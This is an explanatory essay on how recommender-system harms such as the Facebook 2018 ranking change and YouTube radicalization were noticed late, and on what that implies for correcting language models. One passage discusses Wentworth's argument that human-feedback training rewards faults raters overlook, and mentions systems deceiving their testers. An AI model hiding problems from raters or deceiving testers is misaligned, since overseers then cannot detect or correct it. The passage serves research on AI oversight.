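# Slow and diffuse harms of recommender systems, and what they imply for correcting language models

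## Why correcting a system by trial and error depends on fast feedback

A recommender system is software that selects and orders posts, videos or accounts for each user, usually by predicting what that user will respond to. Amazon introduced the first widely known one in the late 1990s to suggest purchases, Netflix followed in 2000, and social media companies adopted them in the 2010s. Recommender systems now choose nearly everything people see on TikTok and much of what they see on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and X. Critics say these systems harm attention, political life and young people's mental health, but researchers have taken years to gather evidence on this and still dispute much of it.

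Companies mostly fix software by trial and error. They release it, see what goes wrong and change it. If recommender systems did harm for years before anyone could show it, this method has a weakness. Some researchers expect the same weakness to matter for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their argument depends on how a feed works and how people learn that it does harm.

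### How an engagement-ranked feed works

Engagement is measured user activity such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains that most large platforms rank posts by engagement and do so in much the same way. When a user opens the app, a quick first pass cuts the available posts down to a few hundred candidates. A machine-learned model then estimates the probability that the user will like, reply to, share or keep watching each one. It bases these estimates mainly on how people with similar past behaviour responded to similar posts. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals.

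Twitter published its formula in 2023, the first major platform to do so according to a second Narayanan essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* The company, since renamed X, released newer code in May 2026, and the description by X (2026) puts the calculation in a single line:

score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of one action, such as a reply, and Σ means the sum of the products for all actions. Likes, replies and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights that lower a post's ranking. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, relays a reading of the source code in which a copied link is worth about 20 points, a reply 5, a new follow 4, a repost 1 and a like 0.5.

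Some invented probabilities show what such weights do. Suppose a user has a 4% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 0.2% chance of replying to it and a 0.05% chance of copying its link. The photo scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04. A provocative political post has only a 1% chance of a like, but a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a copied link. It scores 0.005 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.075 and goes above the photo, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. No engineer decided that provocation should win. The order follows from the weights and from what people do. (Facebook's weights, which changed in 2018, have a history of their own.)

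The platform then logs what the user does with the feed, and engineers train the model on the new records. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half the videos, leaves reactions to more than half a million of them. Training on these records completes a feedback loop that Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) describe in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*: what people engage with affects what the system shows them, what they see may affect what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with next. Creators also make more of whatever reaches more people.

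Platforms rank by engagement in large part because they can measure it. A company may want its users to be content and to stay for years, but it has no good way to connect those outcomes to a single choice of post. It can, however, record immediately whether a user responded to a post. That record can be a misleading guide to what people care about. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared each user's “Following” feed, which holds posts from accounts the user chose, with the “For You” feed, which the recommender system fills. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts in line with them. This mismatch is not in itself a harm, but it means a platform can keep improving its predictions while the feed moves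 away from what its users say they value, without the change appearing in its logs.

### From a harm to its repair

People correct a deployed product in four steps: a harm occurs, someone notices it, someone establishes that the product caused it, and the company changes the product. The feedback delay is the time between a change to the system and reliable knowledge of that change's effect. It ends with the third step, and repair takes additional time.

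A capability failure, where the product cannot do what it is for, may take an afternoon to find, fix and retest. If a chatbot writes a program that crashes, the user sees the crash, nobody doubts where the faulty code came from, and an engineer can repeat the failure, try a fix and run the same test again. But a harm that builds up over months of use, or that falls on somebody who never opened the app, doesn't cause any test to fail on the day of release.

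Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay considers why someone might quit a new app, and how easily the company could detect each reason. If the posts are dull, the company can tell from the user's clicks. If they are absorbing but leave the user feeling bad after two hours, the company can detect that with an A/B test, which gives a change to a random subset of users and counts how many come back on later days. A user who decides after six months that the app has brought no lasting benefit is much harder to learn from, because the company has made many changes in the meantime and can seldom keep a test running that long. A user may also enjoy the app throughout but leave because of what it does to other people or to democracy. Narayanan holds that no experiment on users can measure this, even in theory. An A/B test assumes that each person's outcome depends only on which version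 that person received. If a ranking change damages elections, people in the same country who kept the old version suffer the same damage, so the test shows no difference between the groups. Comparing individual users misses such network-wide effects, which reach people through other people's use of the app.

Delay can enter at every step of the loop, beginning with the harm itself. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, give a toy model of boredom in which a user's attention span on any day is half of the previous day's span plus the quality of the previous day's video, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. With quality steady at 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then falls to 0.5, watch time drops at once to 1, then to 0.75 and 0.63 over the next two days, and eventually settles near 0.5. A company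 that measured only on the first day would see two thirds of the eventual loss, because the rest comes as the user's attention span shrinks. Dean and colleagues point out that standard recommender designs treat people's preferences as fixed and so don't account for such changes.

Harms from recommender systems take time to notice because each person sees only their own feed. According to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, some people may be getting a worse experience than others from the same service without knowing it, because they can't see how it treats anyone else. Complaints help when a specific event causes the harm, but people don't report gradual changes in themselves, such as becoming slightly less patient over several months.

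Once people notice a harm, researchers still have to establish whether the system or something else caused it, which is called attribution. The recommender controls only one link in the loop that Stray and colleagues describe, the link from engagement to what appears on the screen. Psychology and the rest of society govern the others. Someone who watches extreme videos may have sought them out, and viewing data alone cannot separate the person's influence from the system's. The product also changes while researchers study it. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University told the University of Cambridge that technology products change daily or weekly and that research can be out of date before it is finished. If a product changes weekly and a study takes a year, the findings describe a version about fifty revisions old.

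The last step adds another delay, since a company that has the evidence may not act on it, and one without the evidence has an excuse. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) describes a cycle of this kind. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, companies spend too little on safety research and leave the work to outside scientists who lack money and data. Good causal evidence then comes late or never, so governments have weak grounds for regulation and companies have even less reason to pay for research. Matias adds that some executives have allegedly refused to fund safety work until they see causal evidence, while also declining to fund the research that would produce it.

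Two properties of a harm can slow this feedback loop. A harm is delayed when it shows only long after the exposure began. Facebook found that sending people more notifications raised their engagement at first but lowered it over the course of a year. The loss was partly Facebook's own, but the example shows why delay matters, because a test of a few weeks would have got the direction of the effect wrong. A harm is diffuse when it is spread thinly over many people, so that it shows in averages and seldom in an identifiable incident. Narayanan gives the example of an advertisement with a picture of earwax or toenail fungus. If one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the advertising system records a success but doesn't record the brief disgust of the other 999, even though they feel it immediately.

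Leaded petrol did harm that was delayed and diffuse. The lead affected people's minds and behaviour slightly, over decades, across whole populations. The fuel made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory trial would have found nothing wrong with it.

### How many people it takes to see a small effect

Diffuse harms are hard to find because they are small compared with the differences between people. Researchers express the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome. If scores on a well-being questionnaire follow a bell curve with an average of 60 points and an SD of 20, about 68% of people score between 40 and 80. An effect of 0.2 SD then shifts the average by 4 points, and an effect of 0.04 SD shifts it by 0.8 points.

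Researchers can test whether an app causes such a shift by randomly assigning who gets the feed, so that the groups differ at the outset only by chance. Comparing heavy users with light users can't establish this, because the two groups may have differed before they installed the app. For example, unhappy people might use their phones more often. Even with random assignment, the gap between the two groups' averages typically varies by √(2/n) SD through chance alone, where n is the number of people in each group. For 100 people per group that is 0.14 SD, enough to hide most of the effects discussed here.

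Researchers usually want two safeguards. They accept at most a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none, and they want an 80% chance (the study's “power”) of detecting an effect that does exist. The *Statistical primer* gives the values from the bell curve that correspond to these choices, 1.960 and 0.842. The effect d, in SDs, has to equal their sum multiplied by the chance variation √(2/n), and solving for n gives the number of people needed in each group:

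n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Because the effect enters as a square, halving it quadruples the number of people.

| Effect | Shift on a scale with an SD of 20 points | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 4 points | about 390 |
| 0.06 SD | 1.2 points | about 4,400 |
| 0.04 SD | 0.8 points | about 9,800 |

By a common convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations already counts as small. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of studies in that field, which found a median of 25 participants per study. Fewer than 1% of the studies had an 80% chance of detecting a small effect. When an undersized study does find a statistically significant effect, the estimate tends to be too large, because only an overestimate is large enough to reach significance.

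An effect that takes nearly 20,000 participants to detect can matter for a population, even though it is often too small to matter for a single person. If a product lowers everyone's well-being by 0.04 SD, the share of people below the threshold that used to mark the lowest 5% rises to about 5.4%, assuming a normal distribution. Among 100 million users, that is roughly 400,000 more people. The average effect would also be 0.04 SD if one user in 50 fell by two SDs and the rest were unaffected. Stray and colleagues note that effects may be large for a few people, or may accumulate over years of exposure, and that studies of short-term averages would detect neither. They give this as one way to reconcile the small effects in most media experiments with the belief that media matter a great deal.

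A platform with a billion users can fill groups of 10,000 in minutes, so the formula does not limit the company much when it measures clicks. But mood, attention and political feeling do not appear in the logs. Someone has to ask people about them repeatedly and keep those people in the study for as long as the harm takes to develop. A larger sample also does not help with network-wide effects, because they reach both groups regardless of size.

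### The argument from recommender systems to language models

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people really want), made this argument more generally in a 2022 essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth thinks humanity will probably survive advanced AI where developers can do the same, so the danger lies mainly where they can't. In the usual, dramatic examples, an AI system's abilities grow so suddenly that the first version has to be right, or the system deceives the people who test it. Wentworth puts more weight on ordinary failures to notice a problem.

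Trial and error can't fix a problem that nobody notices, and one way to hide a problem is to reward people for making it less visible. If a software executive pays developers for every drop in reported errors, their programs will soon fail silently. Wentworth believes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards answers that human raters approve of, has the same defect because it removes the faults that raters notice and favours the ones they overlook. People can also miss a problem because they don't know what to ask. For example, someone might have an AI system design a cheap fusion generator and share the plans without thinking to ask whether the design would also make a bomb. Other problems take too long to appear, and Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol. One commenter replied that trial and error is better thought of as more or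 less useful than as working or failing.

Wentworth was writing about human extinction. The argument from recommender systems has lower stakes and relies on something that has already happened. It has four numbered steps, the last of which is the conclusion.

1. Recommender systems did real harm. Ranking by predicted engagement made attention, political life or mental health worse for a considerable number of people, compared with what they would otherwise have experienced.
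2. The harm went uncorrected because knowledge came late. Companies, regulators and users would have acted sooner if they had known sooner. This is a claim about knowledge, and it would be false if the companies understood the harm early and chose to leave it alone.
3. Language models share the conditions that caused the delay. Companies release them to very large numbers of people, revise them often and hold most of the data, while some of their possible effects on users would take months to appear.
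4. Nobody can therefore rely on correction after release to deal with the slow harms of language models.

Several researchers who study recommender systems make the third connection themselves. Orben and Matias complain, according to the University of Cambridge, that companies have distributed generative AI products to millions of people before completing basic safety tests. Dean and colleagues extend their point about fixed preferences to language models, because training on a large static dataset does not account for how the finished system will change its users. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) argues that studies of digital harms to young people have had consistent shortcomings, which scientists should fix before the expected wave of studies on AI.

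The conclusion applies only to slow harms. It does not apply to a chatbot's arithmetic errors, because users and engineers can discover them the same day.

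## Facebook's 2018 ranking change: known inside within months, corrected after years

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranks posts in its News Feed, the list people see when they open the app, to favour conversation between friends and family. By the end of that year, employees had evidence that the change also rewarded divisive posts. The company made its main corrections in 2020, and the public did not learn what employees had found until September 2021. The case is known in such detail because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents to US authorities. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, count more than 1,300 of them, on subjects from elections to teenagers' mental health.

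### A new score in little over a month

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less and less during 2017, and they had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the Wall Street Journal reporters Hagey and Horwitz write that people inside the company feared users might eventually leave. Staff never fully explained the decline but suspected that professional video was partly responsible.

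One remedy was to give emoji reactions more weight in the ranking. Since 2016 users had been able to respond to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" as well as a like. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) reports that from 2017 the ranking formula counted each of these reactions as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so the post had probably made a stronger impression. In a message reproduced by Nieman Lab (2021), an employee asked whether the heavier weight would fill the feed with controversial posts at the expense of agreeable ones. A colleague acknowledged that it was possible.

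In November 2017 the News Feed team adopted "meaningful social interactions" as its goal and had until the end of the year to decide how much weight to give each kind of interaction. To set the weights, according to Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how much more their authors would post. A high weight could therefore mean that people found an interaction meaningful, or only that receiving it led them to post more.

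An internal note of 21 December 2017 gives the values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained about five or more different words. The two accounts agree on the point values except for an RSVP, which Hagey and Horwitz put at 30 points. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the people involved were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

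Two invented posts show what the score favours. A recipe that gets 100 likes scores 100. A post attacking a politician gets only 20 likes, but it also gets 10 angry reactions and 3 long replies, so it scores 20 + (10 × 5) + (3 × 30) = 160. It beats the recipe with a third as many responses. If all of its responses came from strangers, the multiplier would cut its score to 48 and the recipe would win. The formula did therefore favour people who knew each other, but it gave a quarrel between friends as many points as any other conversation. (In the live feed, Facebook ranked posts by the interactions it predicted.)

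Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the ranking change on 11 January 2018. According to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018), he expected people to spend less time on the site at first but said the change would be better for them and for the business in the long run. Employees also discussed falling engagement as a motive. The change helped engagement in tests in August 2018, when comments fell more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly improved.

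### The warnings of 2018 and 2019

Some of the side effects appeared in the company's usage figures. By April 2018, according to Metz, staff knew that the new score was reducing Facebook's daily users on Android phones in India. By the end of September, they had identified 11 countries where the feed would show more video to balance the score.

Signs soon appeared that the posts themselves were getting worse. Data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained by email that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. His example was the BuzzFeed list "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, while the company's articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti had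 a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher checked the pattern that November and found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative.

This was a correlation, and an upsetting story could attract both clicks and hostile comments under any ranking. But the researcher saw that publishers now had a financial reason to exploit the correlation. A team of data scientists who took up Peretti's complaint wrote of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news".

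On 1 April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with political parties in Europe. Several parties said that posts about policy no longer reached people and that they had turned to attacking opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties described being stuck in a cycle of negative campaigning. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

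### Why a test on users would miss the publishers' response

The parties and BuzzFeed created a second feedback loop, in addition to the one between users and their feeds. They watched which of their posts did well and made more of that kind, which changed what posts were available to everyone.

Suppose half of a page's posts are negative and half are positive, and the old ranking shows both kinds equally often. The new ranking makes each negative post three times as likely to appear as a positive one, which raises the negative share of the page's posts that users see from 50% to 75%. A trial on a small group of users would measure this rise of 25 percentage points. The page's owners would not react to the trial, because nearly all of their audience would still have the old ranking.

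After the full launch the owners do react, and 80% of their posts are now negative. Users on the new ranking see 92% negative posts (240 parts negative to 20 positive). Suppose the company has also kept some users on the old ranking, as a holdout group, to measure long-run effects. These users now see 80% negative posts, because the owners write the same posts for everybody. The two groups differ by 12 points, although the negative share for users on the new ranking has risen by 42 points since before the launch.

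Facebook kept a holdout group in 2018 and surveyed it, according to *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, an index of the documents by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin. But the company learned how publishers had responded from Peretti, who wrote to it, and from people its researchers questioned in Europe.

These self-reports need checking, however, because the 80% figure is one unnamed party's estimate, and a party that campaigns harshly has a reason to blame the algorithm. Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender examined Polish parties' public posts for a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes (2021) carried. Negative posts appeared to spread further after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost an election, and the governing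 Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' online fighting happened elsewhere.

American data also show a shift around the time of the change. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022) describes a comparison of local party pages on Facebook and Twitter. By autumn 2018, engagement with Republican pages had risen on Facebook but not on Twitter, which makes a general change in political mood a less likely explanation. The researchers thought the new ranking might have doubled shares of Republican posts relative to Democratic ones by early 2019, but they could not confirm this without seeing the algorithm. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called this implausible because the change had reduced the reach of public pages.

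*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) covers a longer period. It uses the lists of pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed and a sample of what those pages had published since 2012. Compared with a projection of the trend before the 2018 change, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher in the first year and 22.1% higher by the fourth. The number of political posts hardly changed, so the share rose because there were fewer posts about other things. Zaman and colleagues interpret this as Facebook filtering out non-political posts that drew little engagement. But their data cover what pages published, whether or not anyone saw it, so publishers giving up on such posts would explain the result at least as well. The researchers also caution that other events in the same years may account for part of the effect.

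More politics does not necessarily mean more anger. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) covers Facebook news posts in six countries and reports that a negative tone made no difference to sharing and was associated with fewer reactions and comments, although outlets varied widely. This casts doubt on the idea that negative posts generally get more engagement on Facebook, but it does not contradict the November 2018 memo, which was about the tone of comments rather than posts.

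*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) tracked American users' clicks on news links from 2017 to 2020. Engagement with news fell until the end of 2017 and then rose until early 2020. Around both turning points, liberals and conservatives moved further apart in the news they clicked on, and the average quality of that news declined. Facebook changed its ranking at about the same times, but the researchers could not separate the effect of ranking from that of outside events. The second turning point, for example, came at the start of the pandemic, in an election year.

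### How Facebook lowered the weights

In 2018 Facebook cut the value of each of its five emoji reactions from five likes to four. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. That July employees proposed cutting the value of several reactions to one like or to zero, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. One employee later explained that colleagues had been cautious because they did not want to value some emotions more than others. Employees raised the idea again later that year, but Facebook left the values unchanged.

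In 2020 Facebook cut all the reactions to 1.5 likes. It then set the angry reaction to zero, in September by Merrill and Oremus's account and around 1 October by Metz's, which cites an internal post of 15 September announcing the plan. "Love" and "sad" went up to two. The invented post about the politician would have scored as follows, if a long reply was still worth 30 points:

| Period | Value of an angry reaction | Score of the post |
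|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2018 | 5 | 160 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 150 |
| From 2020 | 1.5 | 125 |
| From about 1 October 2020 | 0 | 110 |

Even at the end, the attack would still outrank the recipe with its 100 likes, because most of its points came from replies. The angry reaction drew attention when the documents came out, but comments carried more weight. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the Washington Post's headline because "love" had received the same boost as "angry". Users clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week, compared with 429 million for "angry". The harm from the angry weight therefore depended on which posts attracted the angry clicks.

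Facebook's data scientists reported that after the company cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for these effects, but if the finding is right, for three years Facebook had used a weight that did harm without measurably increasing activity.

The 2018 ranking raised a post in a user's feed if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for political and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made this change in spring 2020. An integrity team, responsible for content quality, then asked to extend it to other posts. According to an April 2020 memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch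 the change if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions", a score based largely on comments and reshares. That condition was hard to meet because the proposal was meant to stop promoting posts for attracting comments and reshares. In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Some repairs also failed for technical reasons. Facebook could demote a harmful post by halving its score, and an average post scored a few hundred points. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, so those posts stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

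### Facebook's defence and the limits of the documents

The Wall Street Journal published its account in September 2021, and a group of news organisations followed in October. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the 2018 change was not a "sea change", because the company had already ranked posts by likes, comments and shares. She said the change was based on significant internal and external research, and that Facebook had tested three versions on some of its users before launch. In another statement, reported in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, Facebook said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed and that engaging with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative.

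The documents support part of this defence. The research did take place, and one memo records that users found posts from close connections more meaningful. But a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the survey asked about kinds of interaction and apparently not about what the posts contained. Trials on some users also could not show how publishers would respond to a full launch. On partisan divisions, the data scientists had made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded the wrong posts.

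Leaked documents are good evidence of what someone at the company wrote and when. The note listing the launch weights records a decision, and Stepanov's memo is a participant's account of a meeting. Many of the other documents are posts on an internal message board. A former member of Facebook's integrity staff told Platformer, in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, that anyone could post there about anything, and that people often did so off the cuff and without any part in the decision. Because most names and job titles are blacked out, readers can't easily tell an expert's finding from a passing opinion. One employee wrote that the change had polarized their mother, which is evidence of concern inside Facebook but not of the change's effect on users in general. Even a careful internal memo can't establish how the ranking affected a country's politics, a question researchers later studied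 through experiments on feeds.

### A short delay in knowing and a long delay in acting

Facebook got evidence fairly quickly of how the ranking change affected what publishers and political parties posted. It had a user survey after about six months, an analysis of clicks after ten, and the parties' testimony after fifteen. This was enough for its own data scientists to propose specific fixes, though it was not proof.

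The repairs took much longer. Facebook removed the angry weight nearly two years after the November 2018 memo. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of reshared posts, and the wider tests on political posts came 28 months later. The company could change its ranking quickly when its own usage figures fell. When the same score reduced the number of daily users in India, staff found the problem within three months and had a different mix for 11 countries about five months after that.

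This counts against the second step of the argument from recommender systems, which holds that harm went uncorrected because knowledge came late. Earlier warnings would probably have changed little at Facebook, where an employee had foreseen the problem with emoji reactions before anyone could measure it. Better evidence might have helped more, since Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero after further research showed that people consistently disliked getting them on their own posts. The feared loss of activity did not happen, and an experiment in 2018 could have tested for this two years sooner.

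## YouTube and radicalization: a system that changed before it was measured

Facebook employees had evidence of harm long before the company acted on it. YouTube, by contrast, changed its recommendations in January 2019, ten months after a prominent accusation that they were radicalizing viewers. Most of the careful research on the accusation came later, so it describes the changed system and provides little evidence about the old one.

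### From clicks to watch time

According to Business Insider, when Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, his team cared most about the number of video views. Engineers trained the recommender to maximize clicks, and views rose sharply. But users often moved from one video to the next without finishing. A misleading title or thumbnail was enough to get a click, even if the viewer soon left.

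In March 2012 YouTube began choosing suggested videos by watch time, or how long people spend viewing. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reports that the company explained the switch in August and later extended it to search. YouTube also began crediting a video for what people watched afterwards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people see two video thumbnails. Ten click on the first and leave after half a minute, giving it 10 views and 5 minutes in total. Four click on the second, watch for 5 minutes and stay on the site for another 10, giving it 4 views and 60 minutes. The old objective ranks the first video higher, and the new one ranks the second higher.

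YouTube reasoned in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that people who watched more were happier with what they had found. Watch time rose immediately after YouTube made it the objective. Correcting the earlier objective took only about a year, because its fault was visible in YouTube's own viewing records. The weakness of the new objective was not visible there, because someone who spends three hours on conspiracy videos looks the same in those records as a very satisfied viewer. YouTube later added likes, dislikes and satisfaction surveys to its measures.

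### The accusation of 2018 and the change of 2019

In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recounts her examples: videos of Donald Trump rallies led to white supremacist rants, Hillary Clinton videos to left-wing conspiracy theories, and jogging videos to ultramarathons. YouTube had said that recommendations accounted for about 70% of watch time, so even a slight bias in one direction could have mattered.

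Liu and colleagues distinguish two versions of the accusation. In a "filter bubble", the recommender offers more videos from the side a viewer already favours. In a "rabbit hole", those videos also become more extreme as the viewer keeps watching. A rabbit hole radicalizes people only if the recommender offers extreme videos, people watch them, and the videos change what they believe. No single research method tests all three steps.

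YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would reduce recommendations of harmful misinformation and "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules without doing so. Its examples were miracle cures, flat-earth videos and false claims about the 9/11 attacks. The videos stayed on the site, and YouTube could still recommend them to subscribers. Human evaluators rated a sample of videos, and engineers used the ratings to train software to rate the rest.

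In June, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that Americans' watch time of "borderline" content from recommendations had fallen by more than half. By December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* counted more than 30 changes and put the average fall at 70% for recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. If that is right, these recommendations produced more than three times as much viewing of this content in January as they did by autumn. That is evidence that the old recommender had been an important route to such content, but it doesn't show that anyone's opinions had changed. Borderline videos also differ from the far-right channels that most researchers have studied.

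Outsiders could check the claim only roughly. For *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) trained software to recognize conspiracy videos and imitated YouTube's "watch next" recommendations on more than a thousand popular channels for a year. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) cites this work as showing that problematic videos were still reachable but had become less common in recommendations.

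### Following recommendations without a viewer

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) mapped which channels and videos YouTube's recommender linked together, then simulated a user clicking through the map. They used more than two million recommendations from May to July 2019. The 349 channels they studied included mainstream media and three political communities. "Alt-right" channels promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate, "alt-lite" channels flirted with such ideas but denied being white supremacist, and "Intellectual Dark Web" channels discussed subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views.

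A simulated viewer who started from an alt-lite channel and followed five channel recommendations came across an alt-right channel about 4% of the time. With video recommendations, the figure was about 0.05%. But these figures don't account for personalization, and they date from after the January change. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube might have promoted alt-right videos more widely before then.

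The researchers also had older evidence from 72 million comments. About 40% of the people who commented on alt-right channels in 2018 had previously commented only on channels in the two milder communities. Never more than 6% had started with the media channels. So people did move towards more extreme channels while the old recommender was running, but the comments do not show why. The most popular Intellectual Dark Web channel had about a billion views and the most popular alt-right channel had 62 million, so someone drawn to both would probably have found the milder one first under any recommender.

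Automated accounts, often called sock puppets, let researchers study recommendations based on a viewing history. Software plays chosen videos in a browser and records what YouTube then recommends. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 of these accounts for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Each account played 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, then followed a trail of "up next" recommendations. The researchers scored each video from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right) based on which well-known partisans the people who shared it followed on Twitter.

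The first video on the homepage matched the account's own category 58% of the time for "very left" accounts and 65.5% for "very right" ones, which is a filter bubble. But there was hardly any rabbit hole, since over 20 steps the average score moved only from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right.

The share of recommendations from channels listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of the accounts encountered at least one such channel. Even a low rate can expose many accounts over enough steps. If 2% of recommendations were problematic and each was independent of the last, the chance of encountering at least one in 20 steps would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The lists were broad, though, and included "Socialist" and "Religious Conservative" channels alongside those devoted to the QAnon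 conspiracy theory.

The interpretation of this audit changed before publication. The preprint, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), reported "increasingly radical content", while the journal version found no meaningful increase in ideological extremity. According to the preprint, the accounts were logged out because creating a Google account for each was not feasible and YouTube can personalize through cookies.

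Automated accounts show what the recommender offers to a viewer who follows every recommendation, which real viewers don't do. The results also depend on how researchers build the accounts. Haroon and colleagues saw signs of a right-wing bias, whereas *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023) reported a left-leaning bias using six invented political personas.

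### What real viewers watched

Browsing records show what people chose. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) uses the largest set, from 309,813 Americans on desktop computers between January 2016 and December 2019. It is the main study of viewers that covers the years before the change.

People who mainly watched far-right channels made up about 0.05% of users, and their number fell slightly after a peak at the end of 2016. But they watched more, and far-right videos rose from 0.17% of all viewing time in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019. "Anti-woke" channels, which define themselves by opposing progressive movements, grew from 0.31% to 1.02%. If each recommendation led somewhere more extreme, far-right videos should have been more common late in a session than early on, but they were not. Far-right viewers were also about three times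 as likely as the average user to read far-right websites, which suggests that they came to YouTube with those tastes.

The records do not include the recommendations themselves, so the researchers looked at the page each person had visited just before each video. For far-right videos, that page was another YouTube video 36% of the time, an outside website 41% of the time, and the YouTube homepage 8% of the time. The recommender also fills the homepage, so it could have directly prompted up to 44% of these views. Its full influence could be greater, because someone who discovers a channel through a recommendation in 2016 and returns through an outside link in 2017 is counted as coming from outside YouTube.

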